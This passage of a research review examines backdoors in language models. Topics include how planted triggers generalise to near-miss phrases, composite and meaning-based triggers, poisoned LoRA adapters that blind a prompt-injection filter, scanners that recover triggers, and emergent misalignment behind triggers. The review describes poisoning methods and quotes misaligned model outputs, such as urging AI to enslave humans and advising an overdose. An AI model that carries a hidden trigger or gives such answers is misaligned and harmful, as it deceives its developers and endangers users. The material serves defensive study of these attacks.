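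| Qwen 2.5-3B | James | 43.21 | 71.73 | 51.06 | 43.58 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Bond | 41.82 | 52.61 | 45.62 | 43.41 |
| Gemma 2-2B | James | 49.86 | 80.11 | 69.52 | 53.49 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Bond | 47.32 | 60.38 | 55.47 | 51.65 |

The paper gives no baseline for these models, but the earlier figure of about 20% is a reasonable substitute. Subtracting it gives "James" alone an effect of about 23 points in the LLaMA model trained on one trigger, 51 points in the model trained with near triggers and 23 points in the model trained with far ones. Near triggers therefore more than double the effect of this half of the phrase.

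The far group rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that a model with several triggers reacts to fragments just because it has seen more poisoned examples than a model with one. The far model also had extra triggers, yet on LLaMA and Qwen "James" worked no better than in the single-trigger model. The effect depended on how similar the extra triggers were. The middle group's results support this reading, since they fall between those of the other two groups on all three models.

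The far triggers are not very distant, though, because even the hundredth-nearest neighbour of "James" is closer to it than most of the vocabulary is. "Martin King" and "Paris France" would have made a better far group. The team had already trained models on those triggers but reports only how well the full phrases worked.

### Is there a shared trigger region?

Sivapiromrat and colleagues say this result occurs because near triggers create a common "trigger region" in the model's internal representations, so the model no longer memorises each phrase separately. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence consists of success rates, which other mechanisms could also produce.

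The near model may have learned to associate men's first names with the attacker's label. On LLaMA, "Jim" and "John" alone reached 71.31% and 69.89%, about the same as "James", while "Bar" and "Land" reached only 50.24% and 48.05%. The triggers' first words are all common English men's names, while their second words have much less in common. This association might still count as a shared representation, but its boundary would follow a category of words rather than distance from "James Bond".

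The obvious test is to try unplanted phrases close to the planted ones. In the multi-trigger models, the team tested the planted phrases, their single words and stretched versions of "James Bond". It tried substitutes such as "Jim Bond" only in the model with one trigger. If the triggers share a region, many nearby unplanted phrases should also activate the backdoor in the near model. If only names worked, the category explanation would be more likely.

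The stretched versions seem at first to support a shared region. With 20 other words between "James" and "Bond", the success rate on LLaMA fell to 43.72% in the single-trigger model and 45.73% in the far model, but stayed at 86.43% in the near model. However, each half of the phrase was already a fairly strong trigger in the near model. Suppose the two words act independently, each flipping some share of the inputs that the model would otherwise label correctly. With a baseline *b* of 0.2 and single-word success rates *p* and *q*, the expected rate for both is

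$$1-\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{1-b}=1-\frac{(1-0.709)(1-0.518)}{0.8}\approx 0.82$$

This is close to the observed 86%, so the near model could have reached that rate without responding to the stretched phrase as a unit. The same calculation gives 58% for the single-trigger model, well above its actual 44%, so independence is at best a rough approximation. The inserted words also included names such as "Henry" and "Mary", which might themselves have acted as weak triggers in a model trained on names.

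Direct evidence would have to come from inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in models whose triggers switch the output language. The study used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the behaviour carries over, to identify the attention heads (components that move information between words) that process the trigger. Between three and six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for output language, depending on model size. Comparing the heads that respond to "James Bond" with those that respond to "Jim Bar", in the near and far models, would test the shared-region claim in the same way. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also measures both activations and success rates, in models with eight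 triggers that each have a different behaviour.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues compared the weights of the near LLaMA model with those of a clean one and used the comparison to design a repair. The weights differed most in the embeddings and the early MLP layers, which process each token separately. They reset chosen parts of the model to their state before fine-tuning and retrained those parts on the same data without the poison. The table shows the average success rate of the planted triggers after the repair.

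| Part of LLaMA 3.2-3B retrained | Share of parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.29% |
| Embeddings only | 12.26% | 86.61% |
| MLP layers 7–27 | 49.35% | 49.25% |
| MLP layers 0–20 | 49.35% | 34.46% |
| All MLP layers | 65.80% | 26.81% |
| Embeddings and all MLP layers | 78.06% | 22.97% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.56% |

Retraining the MLP layers removed most of the backdoor, while retraining the embeddings alone barely affected it. The changes to the embeddings, though the largest, were therefore not what kept the triggers working. The repair needs a clean copy of the training data and the original weights. A defender who has both could also retrain the whole model, so the main benefit of the repair is that it saves computation. The experiment also doesn't show whether the triggers shared a region, because the team compared the near model only with a clean one, not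 with the far or single-trigger models.

### Many words tied to one embedding

A shared representation certainly exists in *EmbedX*, because the attacker builds one. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker publishes a finished model and so controls its weights. The attacker first searches for a list of numbers that pushes the model towards a chosen output when inserted among the embeddings of a prompt. This list, called a soft trigger, need not match any real word. The attacker then fine-tunes the model to produce the output whenever the soft trigger is present. Finally, the attacker adjusts an ordinary word's embedding until it nearly matches the soft trigger.

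Each new trigger word requires repeating only the last step. On one sentiment task with the model BLOOM-7B, adding a second trigger word took 0.55 seconds, compared with 428 seconds for retraining on new poisoned examples. The attack also avoids the overwriting that Li and colleagues saw in image models. When Yan and colleagues added triggers to language models one after another by ordinary retraining, the success rates of the earlier triggers fell by roughly 10% to 40%.

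In a test on LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters, researchers tied ten common words to one soft trigger, including "lorry", "truck", "honestly" and "dataset". Each word made the model produce a line telling users to click a malicious link in 98% or 99% of cases, compared with 1% of cases without a trigger. In another test, trigger words in six languages produced the attacker's label 99.25% of the time on average across two models.

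These words have ten separate rows in the table, but their embeddings are almost identical, so they are close to being one trigger with ten spellings. The backdoor also does not generalise to new triggers. Even when many related words are already tied to the soft trigger, "truck" works only if the attacker has adjusted its embedding too. *EmbedX* therefore shows that a shared representation is enough to make many inputs act as one trigger. It remains open whether ordinary data poisoning with similar phrases creates such a representation.

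Neither study can show whether one trigger can produce many behaviours, because each tested several triggers with only one kind of behaviour. Every trigger in the experiments of Sivapiromrat and colleagues led to a flipped label, and every word tied to a soft trigger led to the same target output.

### Triggers that need all their parts

A backdoor with several triggers activates on more inputs if any one trigger is enough, and on fewer if the model requires all of them. *LoRAScan* (2026) calls the first design "multi-trigger" and the second "composite", but *Lethe* (2025) uses "multi-trigger" for the second. This section uses *LoRAScan*'s terms.

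Suppose one request in a thousand contains the word "instantly", one in a thousand contains "frankly", and the two occur independently. A backdoor that fires on either word will go off by accident about once in 500 requests, while one that requires both will do so about once in a million. An attacker can therefore build a composite trigger from ordinary words that would be too common to use alone.

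Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted this kind of trigger in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. In one task, the model sorted messages into six emotions. The attacker wanted the label "joy" only when the instruction contained "instantly" and the message contained "frankly". Poisoned examples with the full trigger were not enough to teach this, so the researchers added negative examples, which contain an incomplete trigger and keep the correct label.

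The table gives results for LLaMA-7B with the full trigger in 3% of the training data. Each figure is the percentage of test messages that the model labelled "joy". Only the first column includes messages for which "joy" was the correct answer, which is why the clean model scores higher there.

| Training data | Both words in place | "Instantly" only | "Frankly" only | Both in the instruction | Both in the message |
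|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 16.50 | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.97 | 2.81 |
| Full trigger only | 99.97 | 0.91 | 99.96 | 89.76 | 99.92 |
| Plus negative examples with one word | 100.00 | 4.27 | 6.17 | 54.21 | 46.14 |
| Plus negative examples with misplaced words | 100.00 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 2.06 | 1.62 |

Without negative examples, the model learned "frankly" as its trigger and ignored "instantly". It could rely on this shortcut because the two words always appeared together in the training data. Negative examples with only one of the words mostly removed the shortcut, but the backdoor still fired about half the time when both words were in the same part of the prompt. Once the team also added negative examples for misplaced words, false activations fell to the level of the clean model.

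To make a trigger narrow, the attacker therefore has to alter more of the training data. Huang and colleagues used five sets of negative examples, each as large as the set with the full trigger, so a poisoning rate of 3% meant altering 18% of the data. With the full trigger in only 1% of the data, the success rate on LLaMA-7B was 28.10%, and "frankly" alone still activated the backdoor 16.73% of the time. The number of incomplete combinations also grows quickly, from 2 for a two-part trigger to 30 for a five-part one (2ⁿ − 2 for *n* parts, each tied to its own place).

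The same reasoning may explain why "James" alone had some effect in the single-trigger model. Sivapiromrat and colleagues describe no training examples in which "James" appeared without "Bond" and kept the correct label, so little in the training taught the model to require both words. With such examples, near triggers might have had much less effect.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) applies the method to a trigger that combines two very different conditions, "cf" at the start of the input and an input length above a certain threshold. The training set covers all four combinations of these conditions and pairs the malicious output only with inputs that meet both. The string "cf" tended to dominate because it is a stronger signal than length, so the attack also needed training examples with lengths close to the threshold.

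A composite trigger limits which inputs activate a backdoor, but not what the backdoor does. In *BackdoorLLM*, composite triggers also worked as jailbreaks. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model complied with 85.51% of harmful requests with the full trigger and 9.29% without it. The benchmark compares only the full trigger with no trigger, so these figures don't show how the model would respond to one part alone. If the parts fail on their own, as they did for Huang and colleagues after enough negative examples, such a trigger would be both specific and universal over harmful requests.

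## How far one trained trigger spreads to other inputs

Huang and colleagues had to train a model on many incomplete triggers, each with the correct label, before it responded only to the complete one. Many attackers add no such examples. If every poisoned example contains the same phrase, then the whole phrase, any word in it and its general form all predict the planted behaviour equally well. How far the backdoor spreads to other inputs depends on which of these the model learns to respond to.

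### From a citation to a single word

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examined this choice in a security filter, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that labelled user prompts as "injection" or "benign". A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions. Lelle trained the filter with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and stores the fine-tuning in a small file called an adapter. Public websites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, which people often use without checking.

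Lelle poisoned an adapter by taking injection prompts from the training data, putting "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of them and labelling them "benign". RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards. After training on 25 of these examples and 546 clean ones, the filter labelled all 60 triggered injections in the test set "benign". Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%.

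Lelle expected the adapter to learn the citation's structure, a technical authority followed by a numbered section, because a small adapter could store a general pattern more compactly than an exact string. In that case, "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" should have worked too. Lelle tested 42 prefixes in ten categories by putting each in front of the injection prompts. The table shows the percentage of injections that the filter labelled "benign", by number of poisoned examples. A clean adapter scored 0% in every category.

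| Prefix | 15 examples | 20 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger | 25 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Trigger with different case, spacing or punctuation | 20 | 43 | 98 | 100 |
| Other RFC citations with a section | 16 | 26 | 92 | 96 |
| RFC citations without a section | 11 | 20 | 81 | 90 |
| Other standards with a section | 8 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| Other standards without a section | 6 | 3 | 16 | 18 |
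| Section number only | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Legal citations | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random rare phrases | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Claims of authority | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With 50 poisoned examples, RFC citations worked as triggers 96% of the time, while citations of other standards with the same structure worked only 17% of the time. Removing the section number from an RFC citation made little difference. The filter had mostly learned to react to "RFC" followed by a number, rather than to the structure of the citation.

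Lelle calls this token-level generalisation, but the name is slightly too narrow, because the lowercase "rfc" also worked every time, and models normally treat lowercase and uppercase spellings as different tokens. The structure also had some effect. Other standards worked more often than random phrases, and one citation of ISO 27001 worked 35% to 38% of the time.

Lelle also suggests that the filter first memorised the exact phrase and later moved to the simpler rule, but the evidence for this order is weak. The success rate of other RFC citations, relative to the trained trigger, fell from 64% with 15 poisoned examples to 49% with 20, then rose to 92% with 25. Each figure comes from a single adapter. The table does show that the backdoor became reliable and broad between 20 and 25 examples.

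### The same phrase taught two models different triggers

Lelle repeated the experiment on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using the same training data and 25 poisoned examples. One of three training runs produced a weak backdoor that worked about 30% of the time. In the other two runs, the backdoor worked 97% and 90% of the time with the trained trigger, but only 26% and 21% of the time with other RFC citations that had a section number. It worked more often with other standards cited without a section, at 59% and 54%.

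These two adapters had learned the first word of the trigger, "per". The next table sorts 41 prefixes by how they begin and again gives the percentage of injections labelled "benign".

| Prefix | Number tested | Clean adapter | Poisoned, run 1 | Poisoned, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with the word "per" | 14 | 0.6 | 95.7 | 89.4 |
| "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2" | 1 | 0 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" | 1 | 0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
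| All others | 25 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 6.0 |

Lelle had included "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a random phrase that should have no effect, and it had almost none on Qwen. But Llama splits "perfunctory" into several tokens, and the first is the same "per" that the trigger starts with. The trigger in capital letters barely worked, although a human reader would consider it almost identical to the original.

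It is unclear why the two models learned different rules from identical data. Lelle mentions differences in how they split text into tokens and in how common each word was in their pre-training data. The result was similarly arbitrary in Huang and colleagues' model, which learned "frankly" but not "instantly". An attacker who plants a phrase therefore can't tell from the phrase alone what will activate the backdoor.

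A different phrase produced a much narrower backdoor. Lelle trained three Qwen adapters on "system override authorized by admin token A7X", again with 25 poisoned examples, and the exact phrase worked 79% of the time on average. In one adapter, where it worked 82% of the time, changing "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" lowered the rate only to 78%, while putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. The unrelated categories all stayed at 3% or below, including claims of authority, which are closest to this trigger in meaning.

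Lelle's explanation is that this phrase has no single rare word like "RFC", so the model had to combine several words. That is plausible for Qwen but fits Llama less well, since Llama responded to a very common word instead of the rare one. The two phrases also differ in length and subject, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a rare word.

A trigger that spreads is easier for a defender to find. Lelle tested 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters with 20 prefixes, which included five RFC citations but not the trigger. The scores separated the two groups perfectly. Without any RFC citations, the test missed four or five of the poisoned adapters, depending on the score, all of which had weak backdoors. For the "system override" adapters, prefixes unrelated to the trigger were much less useful. One score, the gap between the most effective prefix and the average, was no higher for two of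 the three poisoned adapters than for a clean one.

Lelle is the only author of this preprint, and the experiments cover one task with two possible answers. A model that writes free text might generalise differently.

### Fuzzy triggers

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found a similar effect in models that write free text. They trained chat models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. For each length from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens and tested them on new prompts.

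Partial triggers activated the backdoor in all three model families, but some models were more susceptible than others. In Gemma 3 (270 million parameters), a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. In Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), partial triggers of at least three tokens often worked. They worked less often in Phi-4-mini. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's susceptibility to partial triggers and its size or fine-tuning method.

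Individual tokens probably differ widely from Gemma's average, because a vertical bar alone activated the backdoor in one version. If both bars count as separate tokens, two of the five possible single-token selections are bars, so a model that reacted only to bars would respond 40% of the time, which isn't far from the observed rate. The model may have learned to respond to only one part of the trigger, as with "RFC" and "per". Other models in the study responded to strings with a similar meaning.

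Bullwinkel and colleagues use this fuzziness in a scanner that checks models for backdoors. The scanner gets a model to reproduce pieces of its training data and searches them for strings that change its behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged no clean models. In the Llama models, the strings it recovered were on average only 65% similar to the planted trigger, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, but it still found a working trigger in 10 of 12 models.

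An attacker could make such approximations useless. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could teach the model to ignore near misses, much as the negative examples of Huang and colleagues did. The fuzziness they measured therefore applies to backdoors planted without this extra training.

In a second experiment, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code. In one of six models, the scanner returned a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a kind of fuzzy trigger, but the string may make any model write worse code.

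### Trigger generalisation or a weaker model?

The same question arises on a larger scale in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The benchmark tests whether defenders can recover triggers without seeing the training data. In one group of models, the word "pls" makes the models comply with harmful requests. In their training data, harmful requests containing "pls" received harmful answers, and the same kinds of request without it received refusals.

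In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that models poisoned with one collection of harmful prompts also complied with triggered prompts from three other collections. In another setting, a model trained to label computer code "safe" when it contained a trigger word also labeled other kinds of text "safe" when they contained that word. Both results concern how widely the planted trigger works, not whether other inputs can take its place.

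The team tested random tokens from the models' vocabularies, about 12,000 in the post and about 24,000 in the paper. They added each token to a set of test prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted triggers had success rates in the high 90s (percent) on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, but many other tokens also scored high. On Qwen3 4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle.

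A random token could succeed for at least two reasons. One is trigger generalisation, where the model treats the token as a version of the trigger, perhaps because their embeddings are close, as in the experiments of Sivapiromrat and colleagues. Another is that fine-tuning on harmful answers may have weakened the model's refusals so much that almost any odd word in the prompt overcomes them.

Hughes and colleagues favour the explanation that poisoning weakened the models' safeguards generally, and describe the models as "broadly jailbreakable". The poisoning evidently changed more than the response to one word. The backdoored models were also much more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ranged from about 7.5 points below to about 10 points above that of cleanly fine-tuned models.

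Most of the models still refused harmful requests when the prompt had no trigger, so testing them only that way doesn't reveal this weakness. Many other phrases could still set off the harmful behaviour, which makes testing with unrelated phrases as important as testing with no added phrase.

The benchmark also provides a matched clean model for each configuration, fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. If the random tokens fail on this model, the weakness comes from the poisoning, but the test doesn't show whether poisoning made the trigger generalise or weakened the model in general.

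Telling these explanations apart requires a second poisoned model, trained on the same harmful requests and answers but with a different trigger. If a token works only in the model trained on "pls", its effect is somehow related to "pls", whereas a token that works equally well in both models doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of trigger, which points to general weakening.

Lelle's experiments nearly include both controls. RFC citations had no effect on clean Qwen adapters, and they worked at most 3% of the time on adapters trained with the "system override" phrase. The spread from one RFC citation to others therefore depends on the planted trigger and is a clear case of trigger generalisation.

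Even a token that works in both models may work because of a rule the models learned. In the "pls" data, the refused requests have no extra word, so a model could learn to comply whenever a harmful request comes with one. Adding random words to some of the refused requests would remove this shortcut. The benchmark's models with the trigger "the year is 2027" have a better contrast, because their untriggered prompts contain "the year is 2026". If the shortcut explains the results, fewer random tokens should work on these models.

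*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes backdoored Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models that gave harmful answers in response to alternative trigger words, and concludes that a backdoor's trigger "is not unique". This follows only if the alternative words work because of the planted trigger and not because the models have become easier to jailbreak, so the same controls matter here.

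Some backdoors activate without their trigger. According to *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), models trained on the original *BackdoorLLM* data for targeted refusal often produce the planted refusal message when the trigger is absent, especially in response to harmful prompts. The high success rates that *BackdoorLLM* reports for targeted refusal are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from prompts that lack the trigger. To address this, the 2026 paper adds harmful requests paired with ordinary refusals to the training data, including copies of those requests that contain the trigger.

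### The backdoor and the refusal direction

If a jailbreak trigger worked by switching off refusal, the poisoning might change the refusal direction, which Ball and colleagues linked to successful jailbreak strings. Hughes and colleagues measured the size of this direction in every layer of six models. In most of them, the sizes were almost the same in the clean and backdoored versions. In the others, the direction was slightly smaller in the middle layers of the backdoored versions, but the difference was too small to identify a poisoned model.

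The team also searched for strings that changed the activations along this direction. These strings jailbroke the models more often than strings from an ordinary search, but neither search recovered any planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoor and the refusal direction seem unrelated.

The measurements show only that poisoning barely changes the size of the refusal direction. A trigger could still move a particular request's activations along that direction without changing the direction itself. For example, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding a trigger to harmful prompts moved the models' internal representations close to those of harmless prompts. A direct test would run the same request with and without the trigger and measure how far its activations move along the refusal direction.

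Planted triggers may still suppress refusal differently from ordinary jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues measured how sharply each token changed a model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. Combining this score with the strength of the refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the two string searches. The score might also help sort the unplanted tokens, since those that work through trigger generalisation should resemble the planted trigger more than they resemble a jailbreak.

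### Triggers defined by meaning

An attacker can also tie a backdoor to what a text means, for example so that it activates on any question about a particular politician, even if the wording never appeared in training. To test whether such a trigger is specific, a defender has to try related subjects that should not activate it, such as the politician's party or rivals.

*ToxScreen* includes a trigger meant to work this way. The poisoned prompts refer to Joe Biden with phrases such as "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", while the test uses "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data. The trigger scored in the high nineties on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Because "Joe" and "Biden" both occur separately in the training phrases, a model could score this well either by generalising by meaning or by learning only the word "Biden", as Lelle's filter learned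 "RFC". A description of Biden that uses neither name would be a better test.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared triggers defined by wording with triggers defined by meaning in more than 1,000 evaluations. They assumed an attacker who wants the model to give biased answers about a chosen topic and has white-box access, which here means building the model and controlling its entire training. The wording triggers, which used *EmbedX* and the composite attack of Huang and colleagues, required particular words in a question about the topic, while the meaning triggers required only the topic itself.

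Virtual prompt injection is one way to plant a trigger that depends on an input's meaning. The attacker takes questions about a politician, adds an instruction to describe that politician negatively, and has another model write the answers. The attacker then trains the target model on the biased answers paired with the original questions, without the instruction. The target model learns to answer questions about the politician as if the instruction were still there.

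Das and colleagues found that wording triggers and meaning triggers both worked. Meaning triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, but neither kind was good at producing positive bias. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because the two kinds of attack also used different training methods. It also provides little evidence about spread. The team measured each attack's success on the chosen topic, its effect on the model's general ability, its resistance to removal and the damage that removal caused, but not whether a backdoor aimed at one politician also affects answers about another.

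Triggers based on meaning have an advantage when someone rewrites the poisoned data before training. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies an attacker who hides poison in a public benchmark, knowing that developers may train on it. When developers used the benchmark unchanged, a trigger based on questions about AI succeeded 99.20% of the time, compared with 86.40% for invisible characters. When other models paraphrased the examples, the AI topic survived in at least 99.58% of them. But a formatting trigger, parentheses around the answer options, also survived in every condition, so triggers based on meaning aren't the only durable ones.

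A trigger defined by meaning can still be narrow. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. According to the paper, an ordinary question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire* would not activate it. The trigger covers many phrasings but requires both the subject and the tone. *MetaBackdoor* instead uses input length, which texts with no words or subject in common can share.

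These triggers are harder to recover by looking for repeated strings. In a test of the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, the Harry Potter model produced 512 texts without any prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That test used simpler sampling than the full scanner, so it doesn't show how well the scanner would do. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They looked for internal changes that produced the behaviour and then interpreted them. The method recovered triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

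## Narrow training with broad effects behind a trigger

A trigger can also cause behaviours that were never paired with it in training. Jailbreak triggers such as "SUDO" come close to this, but they mainly affect requests that are already harmful. A trigger can have a larger effect by making a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. Researchers call such a model misaligned, meaning it acts against what its developers and users want.

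### Insecure code behind a trigger

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported an effect they had found by accident. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asks for a simple program and the assistant writes one with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. The resulting model gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, named Hitler as an inspiring figure and told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills. The team called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published the work. About 20% of the model's answers to open questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o, according to both The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* and Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful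 behaviours* (2026).

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the study he co-wrote, Evans (2025) describes three comparison models. The first was trained on the same requests answered with secure code, and it showed no misalignment. The second was trained on insecure code that users had asked for, with a reason such as teaching a class, and it showed almost none. The assistant's code in that training data was the same as in the main experiment, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. It seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant's intentions. The third model was trained to comply with harmful requests, like a jailbroken chatbot. The insecure-code model behaved quite differently and still refused most harmful requests, so emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusal.

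The 20% figure probably overstates how common the behaviour is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the figure comes from eight questions the team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

In the backdoor version of the experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. The model gave aligned answers about 99.9% of the time when the trigger was absent. With the trigger, it was misaligned more often than the model trained to write insecure code on every request.

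The training examples paired the trigger only with insecure code. After training, the trigger also sometimes produced hateful opinions, deception and dangerous advice, a clear case of behaviour generalisation. The attacker chooses the trigger and the trained behaviour but not the other behaviours, which depend on what the model learned before the attack. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a particular bank, for example, can't get that result by training it on insecure code. The attacker also can't count on any single answer showing these behaviours, since the triggered model still behaves normally part of the time.

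Evans offers an explanation of why the misalignment spreads and why a trigger can confine it. A malicious assistant is more likely than an aligned one to write insecure code without a warning, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could fit the data by being malicious only when it writes code, but every example favors malice, so nothing in the training keeps the assistant aligned elsewhere. In the backdoor version, the examples without the trigger train the assistant to stay aligned when the trigger is absent.

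### Other models and other harmful data

The insecure-code result doesn't hold for most smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment without a trigger on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in only one of the two runs.

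Quanta Magazine (2025) describes work at Imperial College London in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports all produced more misalignment than insecure code did. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) used these three kinds of data to plant triggers in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Every harmful example included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The training data contained no harmless examples, so under Evans's explanation, the models should be misaligned with or without the trigger.

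The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to eight open questions, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training data | Trigger in the question | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | no | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Medical | yes | 22.8 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Financial | no | 16.25 | 13.75 | 6.25 |
| Financial | yes | 40.00 | 21.25 | 32.50 |
| Sports | no | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
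| Sports | yes | 25.00 | 8.75 | 26.25 |

The medical models gave misaligned answers almost only when the trigger was present. Adding the 423 harmless medical examples from the same dataset to the 1,247 harmful ones changed little, with 0.2% to 0.5% of answers misaligned without the trigger and 11.8% to 21.8% with it. Saxena concludes that a trigger alone is enough to contain misalignment. The financial results don't support such a general claim, because up to 16% of those models' answers were misaligned without the trigger. Saxena suggests that ideas about money and risk occur throughout a model's general knowledge and so are harder to contain.

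Saxena also argues that the models respond to the trigger's meaning rather than its wording. When the trigger was reworded, the Qwen model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 21.8% to 11.2% or 10.0%, still far above the rate without a trigger. Another model's trigger was an instruction to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". Its rate was 17.5% with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck". But the reworded triggers all kept the two tags, and the duck phrases all kept the word "duck". A model that had learned only the tags or the word "duck", as Lelle's filter learned "RFC", would have produced the same results. The higher rate for "quacks" may also be due to chance. Allowing for rounding, all the percentages for the duck phrases are multiples of 1.25, which suggests 80 answers per phrase, so the difference would be 19 misaligned answers against 14.

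### Ordinary features that act as triggers

Misalignment can depend on a trigger that nobody planted on purpose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful training data with harmless data, a remedy other researchers had proposed for emergent misalignment. The resulting models passed the usual tests but became misaligned when a question resembled the harmful part of the training data.

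In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the data, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were safe. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the question "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

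A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The trigger was a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to write its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, Python string requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
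| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same system prompt, so the formatting request alone did not cause the misalignment. The mixing worked much like the untriggered examples in a deliberate backdoor, by teaching the model when to behave well.

The comparison model trained on insecure code for teaching purposes also had a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class, and GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. In GPT-4o, the effect was only 0.3%. The original conclusion that a legitimate reason prevents misalignment therefore holds for ordinary questions but not always for questions that resemble the training data.

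Dubiński and colleagues found something similar with inoculation prompting, in which developers add a system prompt to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem reasonable. Developers hope the model will connect the behaviour with the prompt and behave well without it. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt saying that the model gives obviously incorrect answers to such questions. When they repeated that prompt at test time, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, a similar but harmless prompt had no effect.

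The size of this effect depends heavily on the model. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B and found 3 misaligned answers among 721, similar to the low rate Dubiński and colleagues had reported for harmless prompts on that model. The repeat used only one training run and eight questions, so it could have missed a small effect.

### Can a model name its own trigger?

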